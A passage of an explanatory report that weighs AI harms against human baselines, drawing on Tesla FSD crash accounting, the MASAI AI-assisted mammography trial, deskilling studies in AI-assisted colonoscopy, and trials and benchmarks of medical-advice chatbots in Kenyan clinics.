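*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla, argues that crashes have since grown faster than mileage. It also reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 safety reports. If the crash rate on each type of road had stayed at its 2025 level, that change alone would have raised the overall rate by about 7%.

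### Crashes after a handover

When a driver takes over just before a crash, whether the crash is attributed to the system depends on how recently the system was active. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active within the five seconds before it. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD drifts towards a barrier and the driver takes over eight seconds before the car crashes, Tesla would count a manual crash, while NHTSA would count an automated-driving crash, provided it was serious enough to report.

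Tesla's data don't show how many crashes fall between the two limits. If there were 100, moving them to FSD's record would reduce its 49% advantage to about 35%. A longer window would also include some crashes that drivers caused after taking over for unrelated reasons, so 30 seconds is better for finding defects than for assigning blame.

Tesla's count may miss some serious crashes. In a letter to NHTSA that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June, two Democratic senators point out that a severe impact can destroy the equipment that sends crash data to the company.

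A fatal crash in Texas that month showed that a driver's account can be misleading too. A Tesla Model 3 ran into a house and killed a woman inside, and the driver told sheriff's deputies that driver assistance was on, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). In July, Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported that federal investigators had found that the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down. That overrode FSD, according to Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026).

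The finding makes a software fault less likely, but it doesn't show what the driver would have done in an ordinary car. People also press the wrong pedal in cars without automation, but a driver who hasn't used the pedals for several minutes might be more likely to do so.

### What regulators have found

European regulators have been more willing than American ones to accept Tesla's overall case. The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD in 2026, and by late July drivers could use it in five European countries. EVwire (2026) reports early Tesla figures of no highway collisions in 26 million miles with FSD, compared with 88 in 266.8 million miles of manual driving in Teslas with active safety features. At the manual rate, FSD would have had about nine collisions. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it could reflect when drivers chose to use FSD.

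After the Dutch approval, a Tesla manager told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. The figures came from American data and assumed that Teslas using FSD replaced all vehicles, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). They estimate net system harm, but much of the promised benefit could come from scrapping old cars rather than from FSD. The Swedish Transport Agency said it would examine the basis for the headline figures.

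American regulators have mostly investigated particular failures. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an evaluation of about 2.88 million Teslas after reports that FSD had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). By May 2026 NHTSA had four open investigations into FSD and Tesla's older Autopilot system, including one examining whether a 2023 Autopilot recall had been adequate.

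Clusters of complaints do not always lead to a recall. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

Two months later, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two fatal crashes in the United States in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. FSD is designed to slow the car to a stop if the driver keeps ignoring its warnings, so this safeguard against complacency may have caused the stops. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars stopped because of a fault, an inattentive driver or something else.

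## Breast cancer screening with AI: the MASAI trial

Most of the evidence on driving compares an AI with an estimate of what people would have done in its place. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, Swedish researchers observed breast cancer screening both with and without AI by randomly assigning 105,934 women to one or the other between April 2021 and December 2022. The trial comes closer than any of the driving studies to measuring net system harm directly.

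In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and call the woman back for tests if they suspect cancer. Half the women in MASAI had this standard double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that a program called Transpara gave each of the other women's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were supposed to look at these marks only after reading the mammogram themselves.

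A radiologist always made the final decision. Radiologists were instructed to recall women with roughly the top 1% of scores unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. The trial therefore compares radiologists using AI with radiologists without it, and provides little evidence about how the AI would perform alone.

The women didn't know which arm they were in, so they couldn't change their behavior in response to the AI, for example by ignoring a new lump because a computer had cleared them. The same 16 radiologists read scans for both arms and rolled a die before each session to decide which arm to work on.

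### Interval cancers

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) used the rate of these cancers as the trial's main outcome. It also counted cancers found within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

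This measure counts missed cancers without anyone having to notice the mistake or decide who made it. A diagnosis goes into the cancer registry whether the AI gave the scan a low score, a radiologist dismissed the AI's mark or two radiologists overlooked the tumour.

But many interval cancers do not result from reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 31%. In a smaller review of 46 cases, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists judged 17% to be clear misses and 41% to have shown no sign of cancer, with the rest in between. These figures may overstate the errors, since a faint shadow is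 easier to spot when you know the woman developed cancer.

Random assignment largely deals with this problem. Tumours that were invisible at screening should be about equally common in both arms, so subtracting one arm's total from the other's cancels them out. But they make an improvement harder to detect. If 30% of interval cancers were visible at screening, an AI that caught all of those would still leave the other 70%.

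### The 12% difference

| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers over 20 mm | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI arm had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.92), compared with 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) in the other arm. The rate was 12% lower in the AI arm, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

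MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 20%, so the top of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20, and it was 1.18. This supports the claim that screening with AI does not increase interval cancers by 20% or more, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces them. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time.

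*Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' acknowledgement that the study "was not powered to show superiority". The *Lancet*'s announcement was worded less carefully. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which is based on that announcement, says that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

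A 12% reduction in interval cancers is still the best single estimate. Starting from no view either way, someone who saw the data would consider a reduction about four times as likely as an increase. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a difference of 0.21 per 1,000 women, or 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000. The 95% interval runs from 70 fewer to 28 more.

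The same caution applies to the figures for large and aggressive cancers. The differences are in a reassuring direction, but chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 43 versus 59 more than one time in ten. If the true reduction in all interval cancers is 12%, a trial at Swedish rates would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

The choice of margin is partly a value judgement about how much extra harm is tolerable in return for other benefits. In this trial, the 20% margin corresponds to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, and a slightly worse method could pass that test if the trial were large enough. The main benefit was a 44% reduction in readings, in a specialty that is short of staff. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.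 That can be reasonable even without proof that interval cancers fall.

### What incident records would contain

Under a reporting rule based on involvement, nearly all of the 82 interval cancers in the AI arm could count as AI-attributed incidents, because the software had scored almost every scan. An AI incident database would not include the 93 interval cancers in the other arm, so anyone relying on it would have nothing to compare the AI arm's failures with. The two groups were almost the same size, so in the accounting identity A is 82, B is 93, and A − B is −11.

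In practice, a database might contain hardly any of the 82. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, and about malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI errors fit these categories badly. Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. That isn't evidence of a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Someone could detect a fault only by comparing the device's predictions with the outcomes of many patients.

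A low Transpara score is similar, since it means that cancer is unlikely, not absent. The same trial could therefore produce anywhere from zero to about 82 AI incidents depending on the reporting rule, with the same outcomes for the women.

The FDA receives over two million medical device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*, but few concern AI. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. More than 98% of these reports were about fewer than five devices, mainly a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor. Two reports were classed as deaths, both apparently unrelated to the device.

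Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also searched safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no report or notice for 826 of 903 AI devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903, including 22 with no matching report or notice, so a lack of reports and notices is weak evidence that a device is safe.

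Reports are also rarer for AI devices than for comparable devices without AI, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. AI devices may be safer, or their errors may be harder to notice, and we can't tell which from the reports. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using them to compare devices, citing under-reporting, unverified causes and a lack of information about how often people use each device.

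Device reports are more useful than a trial like MASAI for finding a specific problem. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a navigation system for sinus surgery whose maker added AI after about three years on sale. The FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injuries before the change and at least 100 afterwards. Heavier use or more publicity might explain some of the rise, but investigators still have a particular product and change to examine. MASAI's final results, by contrast, came almost five years after the first woman enrolled.

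### Overdiagnosis

Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, an increase of 29% (95% interval 9% to 51%), with only seven more false positives. However, interval cancers fell by only 11. By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI arm and 355 in the control arm. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should develop similar numbers of cancers, so the 65 extra diagnoses in the AI arm need an explanation.

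Some of the extra cancers found in the AI arm would probably have been found at a later screening without AI. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms or death. A woman with such a cancer may have surgery and radiotherapy that can only harm her. Nobody can identify her, because her records look the same as those of a woman whose life the screening saved. An incident database would therefore omit her, and a count of detected cancers would include her as a success.

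Overdiagnosis would also inflate the trial's sensitivity figures, the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. If all 65 unexplained cancers were overdiagnosed, excluding them would lower the AI arm's sensitivity to about 77%.

An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, argues that the extra cancers suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That argument is incomplete, since cancers that would never have caused harm often have these features too. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

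The remaining 23 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Low-grade in situ cancers are a particular concern for overdiagnosis, but each arm had only three low-grade cases of the most common type, ductal carcinoma in situ. Radiologists using AI found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the other arm. The extra detections are probably a mixture of useful early diagnoses and overdiagnosis, in unknown proportions.

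Later screening rounds could help to separate the two. If AI mostly brought diagnoses forward, those rounds should find fewer cancers in the AI arm than in the control arm. Breast cancer deaths would be even more informative, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) notes that none of the trial's three published analyses had mortality or overdiagnosis as an endpoint.

### Other products, other readers and the time saved

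MASAI used one AI product and one make of mammography machine at four Swedish sites. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, suggests results elsewhere could be quite different. It pooled studies of AI on its own reading mammograms and found an average score of 0.89, where 1 means the AI always ranks a scan with cancer above one without, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the expected range in a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96.

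The radiologists were also experienced, and all but two had read screening mammograms for more than five years. This could matter because more than 90% of scans in the AI group had only one reader, so a novice would usually have been reading alone. Working with the AI may also take practice. Radiologists using it found 20% more cancers than the control group among the first 80,000 women, but 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues thought the increase might reflect growing familiarity with the AI and trust in it.

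In a Spanish study published in March 2026, radiologists did not read low-risk scans. They read only about a third of all scans, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. A summary from France's Institut national du cancer gives a 64% reduction in workload and 15% more cancers detected. Recalls also rose by 15% and failed the study's non-inferiority test. In MASAI, recalls rose by 8%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The Spanish study's detection figures don't show how many cancers were in the scans that nobody read, and finding out would require a count of interval cancers.

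England's health service has begun recruiting for a much larger trial, EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If all of them took part, were split equally between two arms, and had interval cancers at the Swedish rate, the trial would have a slightly better than even chance of detecting a 12% reduction in those cancers. Counting cancers over a longer period would improve that chance.

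The largest effect that MASAI did not measure may be what hospitals do with the time saved. Radiologists in the AI arm did 48,444 fewer readings. Gommers suggests that they could spend the time on other clinical work and shorten waiting times, which might prevent harm to patients who were never in the trial. A hospital could also employ fewer radiologists, and the gain would then be mostly financial. Either way, the consequences belong in C, the change in what people still do themselves, but they fall outside the trial's system boundary because it followed only the women it screened. MASAI also could not establish whether radiologists who rely on AI for years become worse at reading scans without it.

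## Colonoscopy with AI and the loss of unaided skill

Doctors who work with AI every day may get worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling. Several studies of colonoscopy have tested for this. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI detection software draws a box on the video around anything that resembles a growth.

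Deskilling causes harm when the AI is unavailable, for instance during a fault or at a clinic that hasn't bought it, whereas a complacent driver is in danger while the automation is on. In the accounting identity, harm from deskilling belongs in C, the change in what people still do themselves.

Harm from lost skill would rarely appear in an incident database. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma usually doesn't know it, and if a cancer appears years later, there is little reason to link it to software that was off at the time. The OECD's *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medical and Knowledge Work* (2026), an entry in its automated incident monitor, classifies coverage of one deskilling study as an AI incident. But it lists the harm as psychological and the people affected as workers, and the entry wouldn't exist if researchers hadn't measured doctors' performance before and after AI arrived.

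### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

That study was Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a larger trial called ACCEPT. The software then came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors alternated between working with it and without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

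The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. The rate was 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) before AI and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

Budzyń and colleagues then adjusted for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, and for differences between doctors. The adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). The ratio was 0.70 before the adjustment for patients, so these patient factors explain none of the fall.

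On the days when the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3% (186 of 734). That was 2.9 points above the unaided rate in the same months but 3.1 points below the unaided rate before AI, although chance could explain either gap on its own. A trial that compared only AI days with non-AI days would have shown only the gain. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI's benefit in many randomised trials may partly reflect control groups whose doctors had become worse at unaided detection. The same could in principle be true of MASAI, whose radiologists read scans for both arms.

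### Other explanations

The software arrived at all four centres within three weeks, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Sánchez mentions seasonal variation, longer-term trends and a different mix of patients. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists and raised the number of colonoscopies in the study from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, told the Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this heavier workload, rather than AI, might be responsible. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the new patients probably filled slots that would have gone to screening patients, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

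The low rate on AI days is a reason to suspect some such cause. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. That increase would have taken the old rate to 36.5%, but the rate on AI days was 25.3%. Either regular use of AI made these doctors less careful even while it was on, or something else lowered detection on all days. The study did not include similar centres without AI, which could have helped to separate the two explanations.

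Healthier patients are a less convincing explanation, because they should also have had fewer advanced adenomas, the growths closest to cancer. The doctors found about 6 of these per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. However, the numbers are small, and a hurried doctor might also miss small growths while still finding the large ones.

The result also depends heavily on a few people. The detection rate of the five women among the endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two thirds of the overall drop in detections. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest rates beforehand, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since ordinary results tend to follow unusually good ones.

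Reduced effort seems a more plausible explanation than losing, in three months, a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused without it, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using detection software. If so, the doctors could still find the growths when they looked as hard as before.

### Studies that found no lasting loss

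In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They counted the colonoscopies in which an endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

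| Colonoscopies finding a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker. Some did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and on average they were 17 months further into the study by then, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

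Interim results from a British trial are similar. *A Nationwide study of Artificial Intelligence in Adenoma Detection* (Olabintan, Marynina and colleagues, 2025) covers 34 endoscopists at the first eight of 29 hospitals. Their adenoma detection rate rose with AI and returned to its baseline of about 27% when the hospitals switched the AI off.

Both trials tested doctors after they had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may be temporary. Japanese evidence fits that explanation less well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. Unaided detection there didn't decline, and it improved among doctors who had started with high detection rates. An editorial, *Long-term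 learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that it came from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. Three years of practice could also have offset a small loss of skill.

A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raised a different worry, that the software may distract doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. Doctors found larger adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. However, the hospital didn't randomise its patients, and invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so a gap that wide may reflect which patients went to which rooms.

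The research is less conclusive than press coverage suggests. In June 2026, the month the Norwegian trial came out, Scientific American ran an article on deskilling under the words "Early results are in—and they're not good". It cited a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing skills by relying on AI. A later review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence inconsistent, which is fair. The later studies make a lasting loss of skill unlikely among experienced endoscopists, at least after a few months of AI use, but they don't rule out a drop in effort on days without AI.

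### Trials in which AI raised detection

AI's effect on adenoma detection varies widely between trials. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, the detection rate was 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, which covered seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, it was 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without.

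The largest study covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, 42 randomly chosen facilities received the software and 97 did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

This design avoids the problem that Budzyń and colleagues identified, because the comparison doctors worked at facilities that had not received the software. The 54.9% also covers every colonoscopy at the AI facilities, including those where the doctor left the software off. Detection therefore rose even after counting the effect of any loss of unaided skill during the study.

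It is less clear that finding more adenomas prevents cancer. Endoscopists with higher detection rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, but *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the extra adenomas AI finds are tiny and that no randomised trial has shown fewer cancers or deaths. AI also leads doctors to remove 11% to 39% more polyps that could never have become cancer. A Taiwanese trial, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found no difference in advanced adenomas. A 2026 conference study, described in HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*, reported fewer cancers diagnosed between colonoscopies in the AI era, but it was only a before-and-after comparison of 2015–2019 with 2022–2025.

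The fall in the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate could matter even if tiny adenomas hardly do and the doctors found as many advanced ones as before. The letter on the Japanese data gives a reason to treat such a fall differently from a gain made with AI. A high unaided rate probably protects patients because it is a sign of a thorough examination. When AI draws a box around a tiny growth, it raises the detection rate without making the examination more thorough, but a fall in the unaided rate could mean that doctors are inspecting the whole bowel less carefully.

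### How much AI use would make up for the loss

Suppose a hospital uses AI in a share s of its colonoscopies and finds adenomas in a% of them, while its unaided rate has dropped to the Polish 22.4%. Its average detection rate is

s × a + (1 − s) × 22.4%

This equals the old 28.4% when s = 6.0 ÷ (a − 22.4).

A detection rate from another country can't go directly into the formula, because detection rates depend on the patients. The pooled gain of 8.1 points is easier to transfer. Adding it to the old unaided rate gives 36.5%. If the doctors in the trials' control groups had already lost some skill, the gain should be added to the lower rate instead, which gives 30.5%.

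| Detection rate with AI | Share of colonoscopies that must use AI to break even | Average if half use AI |
|---|---|---|
| 25.3% (Polish study) | impossible | 23.9% |
| 30.5% (22.4% plus the trials' gain) | 74% | 26.5% |
| 36.5% (28.4% plus the trials' gain) | 43% | 29.5% |

At the Polish detection rate with AI, even a hospital that used the software in every colonoscopy would find adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is too few to make up for the loss of unaided skill. The four centres used AI in 53% of colonoscopies after its introduction, and their overall detection rate was 24.0%. If AI instead improved detection as much as it did in the trials, a hospital that used it for nearly every patient would find adenomas in more patients than before on either assumption. A hospital with AI in half its rooms would find them in more patients on the more favourable assumption and in fewer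 on the other.

These thresholds are rough. Across the Polish study's interval for the loss of unaided detection, the 43% threshold ranges from 16% to 56%. If there is no loss, as the Norwegian and Japanese results suggest, any use of AI with a detection rate above 28.4% raises the average.

### Testing for deskilling and preventing it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. Researchers would randomly assign some endoscopists to start with AI and others without it, swap them after several months, and measure unaided detection throughout. A change of season or patients would then affect both groups alike. The main difficulty is that doctors who start with AI may carry any loss of skill into the second period, which would lower the baseline detection rate.

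Randomising hospitals, as the veterans' study did, would avoid this if the hospitals with AI also scheduled days without it. Researchers could compare the detection rate on those days with the rate at hospitals that had never used AI. To have an 80% chance of finding a fall in the rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, they would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group. A fall half as large would require about 3,400 in each group, and allowing for differences between doctors would raise both numbers. The veterans' health service can no longer easily run such a test, because it has decided to buy the software for all its facilities.

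Trainees need separate study because someone who learns with AI may never acquire the unaided skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five trials, found that these endoscopists detected more adenomas with AI. It identifies their performance without AI after training as the priority for research.

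Hospitals can try some proposed remedies without waiting for these trials. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study it responds to, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals audit detection with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it off. The audits would supply the rates used in the break-even formula. If AI helps, patients examined during this practice miss its benefit, but van de Sande and colleagues also suggest practice in simulation. They don't regard every loss of unaided skill as harmful, since endoscopists who put less effort into spotting growths may put more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel.

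In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, says he once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic techniques wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it. Endoscopists may eventually be able to do without unaided detection too, but for now they have to find growths by eye if the software fails.

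## Medical advice from chatbots: compared with what?

Doctors read mammograms and did colonoscopies before AI arrived, so the baseline for AI in those tasks is fairly clear. The baseline is much less clear when someone asks a chatbot about chest pain at midnight. The chatbot may be replacing a doctor, a web search or no advice at all, and B, the displaced harm, is different in each case.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people have symptoms that need emergency care, and 60 of them seek it after asking a chatbot. A doctor would have sent 95 of the 100, 60 would have gone after a web search, and 45 would have gone if they had received no advice.

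| What the chatbot replaces | Emergencies missed without the chatbot | Missed with the chatbot | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor | 5 | 40 | +35 |
| A web search | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| No advice | 55 | 40 | −15 |

The chatbot performs equally well in every row, and an incident count would also be the same in every row.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The baseline is easiest to observe when the AI checks a clinician's work, because researchers can watch other clinicians work without it. In early 2025 Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, randomly assigned half the clinicians at each clinic to use a tool called AI Consult. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes during the visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge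 a red warning before continuing, but they can ignore the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Outside doctors rated the records of 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had used the AI. After a month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error was about 57% without the tool and 49% with it, so errors were still very common.

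The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement on treatment errors scored only 0.22, not far above the 0 that chance would produce. This shouldn't favour either group, since the raters didn't know which group each record came from. But they could judge only the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

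The patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones, so patients' satisfaction is weak evidence that they were treated well.

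Korom and colleagues found signs that clinicians were learning from the AI, unlike the Polish colonoscopy study, which found signs of deskilling. The share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings, and barely changed among those who couldn't. The clinicians who saw the warnings may have become better at their jobs, or they may have just learned to write notes that triggered fewer red responses. Testing them with the AI switched off would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI funded the study, and the research team came mainly from OpenAI and Penda.

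Penda's staff filed seven safety reports about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the other group. Reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm. In three of the seven AI-group reports, the AI gave warnings that the clinician didn't see or didn't follow. In three more, it failed to suggest a safer course, for example when a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

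The software also ran silently for clinicians without access to it, so reviewers could see what warnings they would have received. In three of the five cases in that group, the warnings might have prevented the mistake. One of those three cases was a young adult with chest pain who died. An AI incident database would have no reason to include that death, because the clinician wasn't using AI.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at 16 Penda clinics, designed to measure patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit for unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to hospital or a missed diagnosis. There were 102 failures among 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%)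 and 94 among 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

Adjusting for clinics and clinicians reverses the direction of the estimate. The raw odds of treatment failure were about 8% higher with AI, while the adjusted odds were 23% lower, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Some adjustment was necessary because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the control group's. A modest benefit seems more likely than harm, but the trial doesn't establish one. Its designers had planned for a drop in the treatment failure rate from 2% to 1%, and a smaller improvement could easily go undetected.

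A panel of Kenyan doctors did find the AI group's recorded diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often than the control group's. Better plans may make little difference to patients' health within two weeks if most would have recovered anyway. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 4% of them unsafe or inappropriate. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such rare events.

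### NOHARM and errors of omission

Medical advice can do harm by recommending the wrong thing (an error of commission) or leaving out something important (an error of omission). *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that counts both. The researchers began with 100 questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and changed the details to protect the patients. Three doctors rated about 40 possible actions for each case on a scale from 1 to 9. A chatbot commits an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error counts as severe only if all three raters considered it severe.

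Following a model's recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The researchers also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. Wu and colleagues argue that anyone worried about AI advice should ask "compared with what?"

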